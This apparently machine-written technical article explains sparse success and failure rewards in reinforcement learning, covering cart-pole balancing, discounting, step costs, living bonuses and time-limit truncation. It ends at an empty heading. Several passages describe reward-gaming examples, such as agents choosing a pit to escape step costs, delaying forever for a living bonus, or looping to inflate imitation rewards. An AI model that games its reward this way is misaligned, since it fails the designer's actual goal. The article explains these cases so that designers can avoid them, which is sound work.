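# Specifying control objectives with sparse success and failure rewards

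## Rewards given only for success and failure

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to control something, such as a robot arm or a game character. A designer writes a reward, a formula that assigns a number to what happens at each moment, and a learning algorithm adjusts the program's behaviour to maximise the sum of these numbers.

Designers often assign a positive reward to situations that count as success, a negative reward to those that count as failure, or both, and set the reward everywhere else to zero or some other constant. Researchers call this a *sparse* reward. A chess program that receives +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at every other moment learns from a sparse reward, and so does a walking robot whose only feedback is a penalty when it falls. Such a reward takes a line or two to write, but working out what behaviour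 it favours takes longer because nearly everything the program does goes unscored.

### States, actions and returns

Pole balancing is a small control problem that researchers have used since the 1960s. A hinge joins a pole to the top of a cart, which runs on a short, straight track. Left alone, the pole falls over. The *agent*, or learning controller, has to keep the pole up and the cart on the track by pushing the cart left or right.

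Time advances in short steps, often a fiftieth of a second each. At every step the agent reads the *state*, here four numbers that give the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. It then picks an *action*, a push of fixed strength to the left or right. The cart and pole move into a new state, and the agent receives a reward for that step. The agent's *policy* is its rule for picking an action in each state. An *episode* is one attempt, from the starting position until the pole falls or time runs out.

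The quantity that the agent learns to maximise is the *return*, the sum of the rewards still to come, usually with less weight on the later ones:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

Here r₁ is the reward on the next step, r₂ is the reward on the step after that, and γ (gamma) is the *discount factor*, a number from 0 to 1. A reward k steps ahead is multiplied by γᵏ⁻¹, so with γ = 0.98, a common setting, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 14 percent of its full value. Only the next reward matters when γ = 0, while all rewards count in full when γ = 1. Setting γ = 1 works well when episodes end but can make the return infinite when they go on forever.

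The pushes are noisy and the starting positions vary, so the agent maximises the *expected* return, the average over everything that might happen. A policy is *optimal* if no other policy has a higher expected return, and a task may have many optimal policies. *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), the field's standard textbook, builds the subject on the reward hypothesis, the idea that everything people mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward over time.

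### Three ways to write the reward

The agent receives a positive reward of size R, the *success reward*, in a set of states S⁺ called the *success region*. It receives a negative reward of size P, the *failure penalty*, in a set of states S⁻ called the *failure region*. Let s′ be the state in which a step ends. The simplest form of this reward has only the failure penalty.

**Failure only:** r(s′) = −P if s′ is in S⁻, and 0 otherwise.

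Anderson (1987), in *Strategy Learning with Multilayer Connectionist Representations*, trained small neural networks to balance a pole using this reward with P = 1. The failure region consisted of every state in which the pole was more than 12 degrees from vertical or the cart was more than 2.4 metres from the middle of the track. Anderson pointed out that the task has no unique solution, since any path that avoids the failure region is acceptable.

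**Success only:** r(s′) = +R if s′ is in S⁺, and 0 otherwise.

This form is common in robotics. *Learning by Playing* (Riedmiller, Hafner and colleagues, 2018) defines it using a goal state and a tolerance ε. The reward is 1 when the distance between the current state and the goal state is at most ε, and 0 otherwise. The designer can measure that distance using only some of the state's variables. If the goal is to have a block at a certain spot on a table, for instance, the distance need not include the position of the robot's elbow.

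**Both:** r(s′) = +R if s′ is in S⁺, −P if s′ is in S⁻, and −c otherwise, with c zero or small.

Chess fits this pattern with R = P = 1 and c = 0. Sutton and Barto describe a can-collecting robot that receives +1 for each empty can and −3 whenever its battery runs flat and somebody has to rescue it. The constant c is the *step cost*, which is subtracted from the reward at every step until the episode ends. Designers add it to make the agent finish sooner, and it can even replace the success reward. In Sutton and Barto's maze example, a robot receives −1 for every step before it escapes, and its only benefit from escaping is that these penalties stop.

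In most of these tasks, the episode ends as soon as the agent enters the success or failure region, and the agent receives the reward or penalty once. Some designers let the episode continue after success, so that the agent has to stay in the success region as well as reach it.

### Pole balancing from BOXES to Gymnasium

The pole task entered machine learning with BOXES, a program that Donald Michie and Roger Chambers described in 1968. BOXES divided the range of possible states into boxes. For each box, it recorded how long the pole had stayed up after a push in each direction, and it chose the direction with the longer average. Its only feedback was the failure at the end of each trial.

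Barto, Sutton and Anderson (1983), in *Neuronlike adaptive elements that can solve difficult learning control problems*, studied a version of the same task, again with a signal only when the pole passed a critical angle or the cart hit an end of the track. One part of their system chose the pushes and another forecast failure. Changes in the forecast provided feedback at each step, which the reward alone did not. Anderson's networks extended this design. Random pushing kept the pole up for about 12 steps per trial, while a two-layer network averaged about 120,000 steps by the end of its runs, after some 8,000 falls.

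Jervis and Fallside (1992), in *Pole Balancing on a Real Rig Using a Reinforcement Learning Controller*, moved the 1983 controller from simulation to a physical pole. They point out that the controller balanced the pole "as a by-product" of avoiding the cost signal that came with a fall.

Many newcomers now meet the task through *Cart Pole*, an environment in Gymnasium, an open-source library for reinforcement learning. Every episode starts with the pole nearly vertical and the cart nearly central, and the agent can only push the cart left or right. The failure limits are still 12 degrees for the pole and 2.4 units of track for the cart. An episode ends when either limit is passed or after 500 steps.

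Gymnasium offers two rewards for this task:

| Version | Ordinary step | Step on which the pole or cart fails | Best possible return, undiscounted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | +1 | +1 | 500 |
| Optional | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The default reward contains no more detail than the failure-only form. It is +1 on every step, including the one on which the pole falls, so a fall lowers the return only by ending the rewards. Sutton and Barto discuss both kinds of reward. With +1 per step and no discounting, the return is the number of steps before failure. With −1 on failure, zero elsewhere and a discount factor below 1, the return is related to −γᴷ, where K is the number of steps before failure, and this shrinks towards zero as K grows. In either case the agent does best by keeping the pole up for as long as possible. Neither reward has a term for an upright pole or a centred cart, so a pole leaning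 at 11 degrees earns as much on that step as a vertical one.

### Why designers choose them

Success and failure rewards are appealing partly because recognising that a task is done is often much easier than describing how to do it. Riedmiller and colleagues give the example of a robot arm that must open a box and put a block inside. A force sensor in the box can detect the block, and that reading is enough for a reward. The designer also does not need to know how the system moves. Anderson treated the cart and pole as a black box and gave the learner no equations of motion, but the failure signal could still be defined because it depended only on two limits.

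There is also an argument of principle, best known from Sutton and Barto, who write that a reward should specify what the agent should achieve but not how. A chess program should therefore earn reward for winning, but not for capturing pieces or controlling the centre of the board. If captures earned reward too, the program might find a way to take pieces even if it lost the game. Sutton and Barto would instead put advice on how to reach the goal in the agent's initial policy or its initial estimates of how good each state is, where later experience can correct it.

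Riedmiller and colleagues, working in robotics, make the related argument that a more detailed reward inevitably biases the solutions an agent can find, while a sparse one leaves room for solutions that the designer had not thought of and might prefer. Anderson's pole balancer is a small example. When the cart was towards the right end of the track, the trained network held the pole slightly to the left of vertical. This lean required more pushes to the left, which brought the cart back to the middle. Anderson's reward had no term for leaning the pole or returning to the middle. The network learned the manoeuvre because it helped to avoid a later failure.

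This approach can make training slow, because an agent that acts at random may go a very long time without meeting a reward. It also depends on the success and failure regions containing everything the designer cares about. The failure-only formula omits a preference for keeping the pole well clear of 12 degrees, even though that preference is about *what* happens and Sutton and Barto's advice gives no reason to leave it out.

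### Quadratic costs and target regions

Engineers wrote objectives for problems like this one long before reinforcement learning existed. Sutton, Barto and Williams (1991) present reinforcement learning as a direct approach to adaptive optimal control, the branch of control theory in which a controller learns to optimise an objective while it operates. Both fields can therefore work on the same cart-and-pole problem, but they have tended to score performance differently.

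Control engineers usually speak of costs to minimise, and a cost is simply a reward with its sign reversed. The classical choice is a *quadratic cost*. The engineer picks a *set point*, the state in which the system should rest, and charges for the square of every deviation from it. For the pole, a simple version is

cost per step = q₁θ² + q₂h² + q₃F²

where θ is the pole's angle from vertical, h the cart's distance from the middle of the track, F the force of the push, and q₁, q₂ and q₃ are weights that the engineer chooses. Fuller versions also charge for the velocities.

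Suppose the cart is central and the pole leans at 1 degree. At 11 degrees the quadratic cost of the angle is 121 times as large, so a controller that minimises it has a constant incentive to bring the pole upright. The failure-only reward is zero at both angles. At 13 degrees, past the 12-degree limit, the failure-only reward drops to −P, while the quadratic cost rises only to 169 times its value at 1 degree. A quadratic cost ranks safe states but has no built-in limit. It also requires the engineer to decide how many degrees of lean are as bad as a metre of drift, which is unnecessary when the objective is a list of forbidden states.

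*Neural Fitted Q Iteration* (Riedmiller, 2005) introduced an algorithm that trains a neural network to estimate future costs from stored experience. It also proposed a standard way of writing the cost for control problems, which lies between the two. The designer specifies a goal region and a forbidden region. Entering the forbidden region incurs a cost of 1.0. Each ordinary step incurs a small constant cost, 0.01 in several of the experiments, so the policy with the lowest total cost is the one that reaches the goal soonest.

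Riedmiller separates three kinds of task. In an avoidance task, such as ordinary pole balancing, the agent only has to stay out of the forbidden region. In a goal-reaching task, the episode ends when the agent reaches the goal. In a regulator task, the kind that classical control mostly deals with, the agent must reach the goal region and stay there. The episode continues after arrival, and steps inside the goal region have zero cost. Without failure or discounting, the total cost is 0.01 times the number of steps spent outside the region.

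In a regulator version of the cart and pole task, the controller had to stop the cart within 5 centimetres of the middle of the track while keeping the pole up. Over 1,000 test runs, the learned controllers spent an average of 132.9 steps (about 2.7 seconds) outside the goal region, compared with 402.1 steps (about 8 seconds) for a linear controller that Riedmiller designed by hand. The comparison somewhat favours the learned controllers, because their training cost counted steps outside the goal region, which is also what the test measured. Riedmiller had chosen the linear controller's settings for stability and to keep its pushes within the permitted force. The result still shows that a cost made of two regions and a constant can produce precise control when the designer makes the goal region small.

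This stricter standard puzzled Sharma (2016), who was used to counting balanced steps. In *Cart pole regulator with neural network apporimation*, a thread on a reinforcement learning mailing list, Riedmiller explained that holding a system at a set point within a tolerance band is more ambitious than keeping the pole up, and closer to what people expect of a classical controller. The tolerance band still differs from a quadratic cost because all positions inside it are equally good.

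Twenty years after the original paper, Lange, Hafner and Riedmiller (2025), in *NFQ2.0*, applied the scheme to a physical cart built from standard industrial parts. The pole starts hanging down, and the agent has to swing it up and balance it. Hitting the end of the track carries a penalty of 1.0 and ends the episode. Each step in a strip just inside either end carries a penalty of 0.05, to protect the hardware, and each ordinary step carries a penalty of 0.01. With γ = 0.98, the discounted penalties for an endless run of ordinary steps add up to only 0.5, so the agent cannot reduce its total penalty by crashing on purpose.

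Lange and colleagues also depart from a purely sparse cost, because a graded cost guides exploration and speeds up learning. Near the middle of the track, the step cost is 0.01 when the pole hangs down and falls smoothly to zero as the pole rises to upright. They compute this cost from the cosine of the pole's angle, so near upright it is almost exactly proportional to the square of the angle, as in a classical quadratic cost.

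## What the agent is asked to maximise

When reaching either the success region or the failure region ends the episode, the return under a sparse reward has at most one nonzero term, apart from any per-step penalties. The expected return therefore has a short exact formula.

### The expected return

Let T be the step on which the episode ends, and leave out the step cost. An episode that ends in the success region has a return of γᵀ⁻¹R, and one that ends in the failure region has a return of −γᵀ⁻¹P. An episode that reaches neither has a return of 0. Averaging over everything that might happen gives

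E[G] = R·D⁺ − P·D⁻

D⁺ is the expected discount at success. It is the average over all episodes, where each episode counts as γᵀ⁻¹ if it succeeds and 0 otherwise. D⁻ is the same average for failure.

Suppose γ = 0.9 and R = P = 1, and an agent succeeds at step 3 half the time and fails at step 2 the other half. Then D⁺ = 0.5 × 0.81 = 0.405 and D⁻ = 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, so the expected return is −0.045. Success and failure are equally likely and their rewards are the same size, but the return is negative because the failures come sooner and are discounted less.

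The success half of this formula appears in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues, 2025) and *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026). Adalat et al. count steps from zero, so they write γᵀ where the formula above has γᵀ⁻¹. The extra factor of γ multiplies every return equally, so it doesn't change which policy is best.

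### No discounting

With γ = 1, every discount equals 1 and the formula reduces to

E[G] = R·Pr(success) − P·Pr(failure)

A policy's expected return depends only on its probabilities of success and failure, not on how long it takes or which states it passes through.

If every episode ends in either success or failure, the expression becomes (R + P)·Pr(success) − P. The best policy is the one most likely to succeed, and the sizes of R and P do not affect how policies rank. They matter when the agent can also avoid both regions and collect 0. With R = P, for example, attempting the task is better than avoiding both regions only if the probability of success is above one half.

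*Heuristic Search for Generalized Stochastic Shortest Path MDPs* (Kolobov, Mausam and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of shutting down a nuclear reactor. An engineer planning the shutdown wants the sequence of actions most likely to succeed, and can specify this with a reward of 1 for a completed shutdown, no penalties and no discounting. The alternative is to set penalties for each movement of the control rods and for a failed shutdown, but these are hard to estimate. *Maximizing the probability of attaining a target prior to extinction* (2009) treats the general problem of reaching a target set before leaving a safe set, again with a reward of 1 on the target. No failure penalty is necessary, because an agent that leaves the safe set can no longer earn the reward.

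### Failure penalties alone

A failure-only reward of −P with γ = 1 gives an expected return of −P·Pr(failure), so the agent minimises the probability of ever failing. If failure is eventually certain under every policy, every policy has a return of −P and the agent gains nothing by delaying failure.

With discounting, however, a failure at step T contributes −P·γᵀ⁻¹ to the return, so an agent that cannot avoid failure does best to delay it, as in pole balancing. With P = 1 and γ = 0.99, failing at step 10 gives a return of −0.91, failing at step 100 gives −0.37 and failing at step 500 gives −0.007.

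The agent may also delay failure at the expense of avoiding it. A policy that certainly fails at step 500 has an expected return of −0.007, while one that has a 1 percent chance of failing at step 1 and otherwise never fails has an expected return of −0.01, so the agent prefers the first. A designer who cares about the whole working life of a machine would choose the second.

Every policy that never fails has a return of 0, with or without discounting. A policy that keeps the pole upright forever therefore has the same return as one that lets it swing between 11 degrees left and 11 degrees right forever. The reward gives no basis for choosing between them, so something else determines how far the pole stays from failure.

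### Success rewards alone

In an exercise by Sutton and Barto, a designer gives a robot in a maze a reward of +1 for escaping and 0 at all other times, treats each run as an episode and does not discount rewards. After a good deal of training, the robot is no better at escaping. Sutton and Barto ask what has gone wrong, and whether the designer has told the robot what to achieve.

The designer wants the robot to escape quickly, but the return is 1 for every run that ends in escape, whether it lasts 20 steps or 20,000. In a finite maze with no traps, a robot that wanders at random eventually gets out with probability 1, so random wandering is already an optimal policy.

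A discount factor below 1 makes an early escape worth more than a late one. With γ = 0.99, escaping at step 20 is worth 0.83 and escaping at step 200 is worth 0.14. A step cost also favours early escape, but it has its own side effects.

An agent that maximises undiscounted success rewards can loop forever even when it knows the exact value of every state. In the reactor example, the operator can insert the control rods, raise them and insert them again without penalty. The shutdown is as likely to succeed after this loop as before it, so an agent that compares only the values of the next states may keep repeating it. Kolobov and colleagues show that a policy can pick a highest-valued action at every step and still never reach the goal. They therefore search only among policies that do reach it.

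### Discounting as a random stop

The discount factor γ can also be read as the probability that the episode continues after each step, as in *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2021). This makes its effect on risk easier to see. Under this reading, γ = 0.99 means that the episode has a 1% chance of being called off after each step, with no reward or penalty.

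An agent that would succeed at step T has to survive T − 1 of these draws, which happens with probability γᵀ⁻¹. D⁺ is therefore the probability of succeeding before the random stop, and D⁻ is the probability of failing before it. Because the episode is more likely to stop before a later outcome, delay lowers both the expected reward for success and the expected penalty for failure.

Discounting makes the agent guard against a random end to the episode, which does not happen in most tasks. If the real system does have a constant chance of being switched off at each step, the discounted return is a fair description of the designer's problem. *Maximizing the probability of attaining a target prior to extinction* uses a similar random time limit and warns against making it too short, since the agent may then have little chance of reaching the target.

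### Success that does not end the episode

So far the agent has collected the success reward once. If the episode continues and the agent receives R on every step inside the success region, staying there for ever is worth up to 1/(1 − γ) = 100 with R = 1 and γ = 0.99. If the agent receives R only on entering the region, it collects more by leaving and re-entering. These are different tasks, although a designer might describe any of them as "+1 for reaching the goal".

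In the Farama Foundation's *Point Maze*, an agent pushes a ball through a simulated maze. The sparse reward is 1 when the ball is within half a metre of the target and 0 otherwise. The user can change what happens when the ball arrives, which changes the best policy even though the reward formula stays the same. If the episode ends, the best policy is to reach the target. If the episode continues with the target in the same place, the best policy is to reach it and stay there. If the target moves after each arrival, the best policy is to reach one target after another.

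In the Farama Foundation's *Reach*, a robot arm has 50 steps, or two seconds, to move its gripper to a random point and keep it there. The reward is −1 on each step when the gripper is more than 5 centimetres from the target and 0 otherwise. Reaching the target does not end the episode, which makes this a regulator task in Riedmiller's sense. An arm that swings through the target therefore scores worse than one that stops there.

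Repeated rewards can also make an agent gamble with success. Voloshin and colleagues (2023), in *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay*, consider an agent that should keep returning to success states for ever. Its first action decides everything:

- Action A leads to a success state for certain, and the agent then returns to it every second step.
- Action B leads with probability α to a success state that the agent occupies on every step, and otherwise to a dead end with no reward.

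With α = 0.6 and γ = 0.99, action A is worth 1/(1 − γ²), or about 50, while action B is worth 0.6 × 100 = 60. The agent picks B and accepts a 40 percent chance of never succeeding. Moving γ closer to 1 does not help, because A then yields an average of 1/2 per step and B an average of α, so the agent still prefers B whenever α is above 1/2. Voloshin and colleagues instead discount by the number of visits to success states and ignore the time between them. Action A is then worth 100, while B is still worth 60.

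### A fast, risky route and a slow, safe one

Return to episodes that end on success, and suppose that a robot can take either of two routes to its goal. Route A succeeds at step 10 with probability 0.95 and fails at step 5 with probability 0.05. Route B always succeeds, at step 40. With R = 1, the expected returns are

Route A: 0.95γ⁹ − 0.05γ⁴P

Route B: γ³⁹

| γ | P | Route A | Route B | Better route |
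|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0 | 0.87 | 0.68 | A |
| 0.99 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.68 | A |
| 0.99 | 10 | 0.39 | 0.68 | B |
| 0.999 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.96 | B |
| 1 | 1 | 0.90 | 1.00 | B |

With γ = 0.99 and a penalty P equal to the success reward, the optimal policy takes the faster route, which fails 1 time in 20, even though route B never fails. Route B becomes better only when P exceeds about 4. With γ = 1, route B is better even with no penalty, so discounting alone can make the agent trade safety for speed.

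Discounting can make the agent accept a large risk of failure to save a little time. At γ = 0.99, a delay of 30 steps multiplies the value of success by 0.99³⁰, or about 0.74. With no failure penalty, the agent would choose the 10-step route as long as it succeeded more than 74 percent of the time. With a failure penalty of P = 1, it would still accept a failure rate of up to about 13 percent. On a controller that acts 50 times a second, like many pole balancers, those 30 steps last 0.6 seconds. Few designers would knowingly accept a 13 percent chance of a crash to save 0.6 seconds, but they may set γ to 0.99 without noticing that it implies this trade-off.

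The discount also applies per step rather than per second. If an engineer doubles the control rate without changing γ, each second of delay is discounted over twice as many steps, so the agent becomes more willing to take risks to save time.

Koenig and Liu (2002) studied this problem in *The Interaction of Representations and Planning Objectives for Decision-Theoretic Planning Tasks*, for robots that might fall down a staircase or get stuck on a steep slope. For such robots, reaching the goal usually matters much more than travel time. They showed that when the goal reward is discounted, the plan with the highest expected return may risk missing the goal even when another plan is certain to reach it. They interpret discounting as modelling an agent that is "optimistic in the face of uncertainty".

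The optimism comes from the shape of the curve γᵀ⁻¹, which falls steeply at first and then flattens out. At γ = 0.99, arriving at step 21 for certain is worth 0.818. An even chance of arriving at step 1 or step 41 has the same average arrival time but is worth 0.834, because arriving 20 steps earlier adds more value than arriving 20 steps later removes. Without a failure penalty, a robot that falls down the stairs and never arrives gets 0, barely less than the 0.007 it would get for arriving at step 500.

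### How close to 1 the discount factor has to be

As γ approaches 1, the expected discount at success approaches the probability of success. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) proves this by showing that the discount tends to 1 for an agent that eventually reaches the goal and is always 0 for an agent that never does. In practice, choosing γ is difficult because how close to 1 it must be depends on the task.

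Ayoub and colleagues give a useful approximation for success-only rewards when γ is near 1:

D⁺ ≈ p·[1 − (1 − γ)(L − 1)]

Here p is the probability of success and L is the average number of steps that successful episodes take. The leading term is p, and the number of steps enters only through the small factor 1 − γ. For a finite set of policies and a limit on episode length, they prove that there is a γ below 1 above which the optimal policy has the highest possible success rate and, among policies with that rate, the shortest average path to success. Below that value, a quicker but less reliable policy can be optimal. For the two routes, the optimal choice changes at γ ≈ 0.9983 with no failure penalty and at γ ≈ 0.9965 with P = 1.

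A designer rarely knows p and L for every policy in advance, but Adalat and colleagues give a bound that requires knowing only the maximum episode length H. If γ is at least (1 − ξ)^(1/H), the discounted return of a success-only reward with R = 1 is at most ξ below the true success probability for every policy. For ξ = 0.05, the bound gives a γ of about 0.9987 when episodes last at most 40 steps and about 0.9999 when they last at most 500. The bound is cautious because it allows for success on the last step, but common settings such as 0.98 and 0.99 are well below both values.

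Ayoub and colleagues also tested discounting on language models that write out their reasoning before answering a maths problem. Each token of reasoning (a word or part of one) counted as a step, and a correct answer earned a reward that shrank with the number of steps. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, discounting cut the average response of Qwen2.5 7B-Instruct from 218 tokens to 170, while accuracy stayed at 91.1 percent. The equal accuracy is partly due to selection, because the researchers reported the setting with the shortest responses among those that matched the undiscounted model's accuracy in training. Lower values of γ kept shortening a smaller model's responses but could also reduce its accuracy, as the theory predicts.

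Some designers want to trade reliability for speed, but γ is an awkward control for doing so. *C-Learning* (2020), which trains agents to reach goals, considers letting an operator adjust γ after training but uses a fixed deadline instead, partly because people find a deadline easier to interpret. For example, an operator can give a robot 40 steps to reach its goal, and the agent then maximises its chance of arriving in time.

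A designer who has to keep γ below 1 can remove the bias by changing when the reward arrives. Adalat and colleagues prove that discounting is harmless if every episode has the same length and the agent receives its reward at the end, because every return then shrinks by the same factor. With γ = 0.99 and P = 1, if the robot received its reward or penalty at step 40 on either route, route A would be worth 0.61 and route B 0.68.

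## Step costs, time limits and episode endings

A step cost lowers the return of longer episodes, and failing is sometimes the quickest way to end an episode. Suppose an agent is ten steps from its goal and one step from a pit, and reaching either ends the episode. Each step, including the last, gives a reward of −1, and there is no success reward or discounting. Walking to the goal gives a return of −10. Stepping into the pit gives −1 − P, where P is the failure penalty, so an agent that maximizes return will choose the pit whenever P is below 9.

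A fall penalty of P = 5 is too small, even though it is five times the penalty for a step, because falling into the pit saves nine steps. The same agent behaves well when it starts three steps from the goal, since reaching the goal returns −3 and falling into a pit one step away returns −6. A designer who tests the agent only from starting points near the goal will not see the problem.

A success reward makes the goal more attractive. If reaching the goal in the pit example earns R = 5, the agent prefers the pit only when P is below 4. *Learning Sparse Control Tasks from Pixels by Latent Nearest-Neighbor-Guided Explorations* (Zhao, Topcu and colleagues, 2023) gives a robot arm a positive reward for completing its task and a negative reward on every other step.

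### A grid world with two exits

The step cost also affects how much risk an agent takes on the way to its goal. The standard example is in *Making Complex Decisions*, chapter 17 of the third edition of Russell and Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. An agent starts in the bottom-left corner of a grid with four columns and three rows. The top-right corner is an exit worth +1, and the square below it is an exit worth −1. A wall fills the second square of the middle row.

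Each move goes in the intended direction 80 percent of the time and slips sideways 20 percent of the time, 10 percent to each side. An agent that bumps into a wall stays where it is. There is no discounting, and every square other than the exits gives the same step reward. Changing only that number changes the best policy:

| Step reward | Best policy |
|---|---|
| −1.6284 or lower | Rush to the nearest exit, even if it is the −1 exit |
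| −0.4278 to −0.0850 | Take the shortest route to the +1 exit and risk slipping into the −1 exit |
| −0.0221 to 0 | Take no risk of slipping into the −1 exit |
| Above 0 | Avoid both exits forever |

Six other policies are optimal at step rewards outside these bands. With the book's default step reward of −0.04, an agent in the third square of the bottom row takes the long way round to the +1 exit. The shortcut, which passes beside the −1 exit, becomes better when the step reward falls to about −0.045. Changing the step reward from −0.04 to −0.05 therefore produces a riskier route.

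The −0.0221 threshold comes from the choice the agent faces in the bottom-right corner, directly below the −1 exit. It can push down against the wall until it slips left, which takes ten steps on average but never leads into the −1 exit. Or it can try to move left, which takes about 1.1 steps on average but ends in the −1 exit one time in nine.

The agent can expect a return of about 0.77 from the square to the left, so it loses about 1.77 if it lands in the −1 exit instead. Moving left directly has a one in nine (11 percent) chance of ending there, which is an expected loss of about 0.197. Pushing against the wall avoids that risk but takes 8.9 more steps on average, so the two choices are equally good when each step costs about 0.022. If steps cost more than that, the agent moves left directly and accepts the risk to save time.

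### Adding a constant to every reward

The grid's step reward matters because the agent can choose when the episode ends. In an endless task, adding the same constant to every reward changes nothing, as Sutton and Barto ask their readers to prove. If the constant is k, the new return is

G′ = (r₁ + k) + γ(r₂ + k) + γ²(r₃ + k) + … = G + k/(1 − γ)

Every policy gains the same amount, so their ranking stays the same. An episode that ends after T steps has only T rewards, and its return becomes

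G′ = G + k(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ)

or G + kT without discounting. A positive constant now favours long episodes and a negative one favours short episodes.

Adding 2 to every reward in the pit example changes the reward per step from −1 to +1. Walking to the goal now returns 10, but an agent that avoids both endings can collect unlimited reward. Gymnasium's default Cart Pole reward of +1 per step is just as sensitive to constant shifts. Subtracting 1 makes every reward zero, so every policy is optimal. Subtracting 2 makes every reward −1, so the best policy is to drop the pole as fast as possible.

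Sutton and Barto treat the end of an episode as a move into an *absorbing state* that the agent never leaves and where every reward is zero. Adding a constant to the step rewards would be harmless if the designer also added it to these zeros, but in practice designers leave the zeros unchanged. The agent therefore gains by ending the episode if step rewards are negative and by prolonging it if they are positive.

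### Living bonuses

Designers often give walking robots a *living bonus*, a small positive reward for every step on which the robot stays upright. This works well when staying upright is most of the task. If the agent is supposed to finish something, however, the bonus rewards it for delaying.

Suppose an agent receives a living bonus of b per step and is one step from success, which would earn R and end the episode. If it waits one step first, it gets b + γR, where γ is the discount factor. Waiting is better when b is greater than (1 − γ)R, and the agent then has the same reason to wait at every later step. With R = 1 and γ = 0.99, a living bonus just over 0.01 is enough to keep the agent from ever finishing.

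Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, found the same problem in imitation learning, where an agent learns from an expert's demonstrations. In the methods they studied, a classifier called the *discriminator* gives each of the agent's steps a score D between 0 and 1 for how much it resembles the expert's behaviour. The algorithm turns this score into a reward, commonly using either −log(1 − D), which is never negative, or log D, which is never positive. In both cases the absorbing state gets zero reward.

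The smallest example has two ordinary states and a goal. The expert goes from the first state to the second and then to the goal. With γ = 0.99, the first move earns about 0.3 and the second about 0.477, for a return of about 0.77. The agent is supposed to copy the expert, but it gets a higher return, about 1.06, if it steps back to the first state once after reaching the second and then repeats the expert's route, even though the backward step earns almost nothing.

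The bias can also make a method look better than it is. Kostrikov and colleagues trained an agent on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, using an untrained discriminator that returned 0.5 for everything. The agent therefore received a constant living bonus and no information about the expert. It still scored around 1,000, about a third of the expert's score, and beat an agent that directly copied the demonstrations.

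The formula that gives only positive rewards failed completely on two tasks for a simulated robot arm. The tasks were to reach a block as quickly as possible and to push one block next to another, and the researchers provided 600 human demonstrations. A third formula can give positive or negative rewards, but they tend to be negative early in training because the discriminator easily distinguishes an untrained agent from the expert. Agents trained with this formula often learn to end the episode early instead of imitating the expert.

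Kostrikov and colleagues solve this by also learning a reward for the absorbing state, so that the discriminator can classify ending the episode as something the expert would or would not do. With this change the arm quickly learned both tasks. A designer who writes rewards by hand can make a similar check by comparing a return of zero from now on with the return the agent would get by continuing.

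### Time limits that belong to the task

Many episodes end because time runs out. In some tasks the deadline is real, so the best action depends on how much time is left. In Russell and Norvig's grid, for example, an agent in the third square of the bottom row with three steps left has to take the shortcut past the −1 exit to have any chance of reaching +1, but with a hundred steps left it can go the long way round.

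*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) uses a driving task with a sparse success reward. A car starts in a slow queue, nine places from its exit, and receives a reward of 1 for reaching it. Staying in the queue moves it forward half the time. Overtaking moves it forward 80 percent of the time, but 10 percent of the time it causes a crash that ends the episode.

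A car that always stays in the queue needs 18 steps on average. One that always overtakes needs about 10, but it reaches the exit only about 35 percent of the time. Since a crash and a missed deadline both return zero, a driver who is running out of time loses nothing by overtaking. An agent that received the remaining time as an input learned to choose its actions based on that time and its distance from the exit. Agents without this input settled on various fixed mixtures of the two actions, none of them optimal.

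An agent that observes the remaining time can also learn behaviour that makes sense only if nothing happens after the deadline. When Pardo and colleagues gave the Hopper agent the remaining time as an input, it learned to throw itself forward just before the end to gain extra distance, although it would then fall over.

### Time limits that exist only for training

More often the task has no deadline, and researchers cut episodes short so that the agent sees a wider range of situations. A common mistake is to treat this cutoff as a real ending.

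The mistake matters because most learning algorithms *bootstrap*, which means that they use one estimate to improve another. The *value* of a state is the return that the agent can expect from there. After a step with reward r that leads to state s′, the algorithm moves its estimate for the previous state towards a target:

- **The task has ended:** target = r
- **The task continues:** target = r + γV(s′), where V(s′) is the estimated value of s′

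Suppose a Cart Pole agent has learned to balance the pole indefinitely and reaches the 500-step limit. With a reward of +1 per step and γ = 0.99, the value of its state is 100. If the algorithm treats the time limit as an ending, it uses 0 instead, as if the pole had fallen. With a step cost, the same mistake makes the algorithm overestimate the value. If an agent receives −1 per step in a maze and is still wandering when time runs out, the algorithm assigns it the same future value of 0 as an agent that has just escaped.

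Pardo and colleagues address this by continuing to bootstrap when time runs out and stopping only at true terminal states. Hopper agents trained this way on 200-step episodes learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours. In another task, an agent earned a reward of 1 each time it pushed a cube to a target, which then moved. After training on 50-step episodes, the agent that bootstrapped at time limits reached far more targets in 1,000-step test episodes than the standard agent did.

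The correction also helped in a maze with a step cost of 1 and a limit of 200 steps. Earlier work had found that storing more past experience made learning much worse there. With bootstrapping at the time limit, the agent learned much faster and the amount of stored experience hardly mattered.

### Termination and truncation

Standard software now distinguishes two kinds of episode ending. *Termination* means the agent has reached an ending defined by the task, such as success or a fall. *Truncation* means something outside the task, usually a time limit, has cut the episode short.

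Gym, the library that became Gymnasium, used to return the same "done" signal whether an episode terminated or reached a time limit. It recorded the reason in a separate field, which many users did not know about. The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API* reports that only one of the top four Google results for "DQN tutorial" in July 2022 handled time limits correctly (DQN is a popular learning algorithm).

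Version 0.26 of Gym replaced "done" with two signals. The developers rejected alternatives that would have let old code keep running, because users would then have had no reason to fix it. The current documentation, *Handling Time Limits*, gives the correct target as

target = r + γ(1 − terminated)V(s′)

where "terminated" is 1 if the task has ended and 0 otherwise. A deadline that belongs to the task counts as termination, and the agent then needs the remaining time as an input.

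The designer has to decide which endings belong to the task, because the software cannot. The Farama Foundation lists a robot going out of bounds as a possible truncation, which is reasonable if the boundary is the edge of the laboratory. If it is the edge of a cliff, the designer has to mark crossing it as termination. Otherwise the algorithm will estimate future rewards as if the robot could continue from there.

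### Learning from a step cost alone
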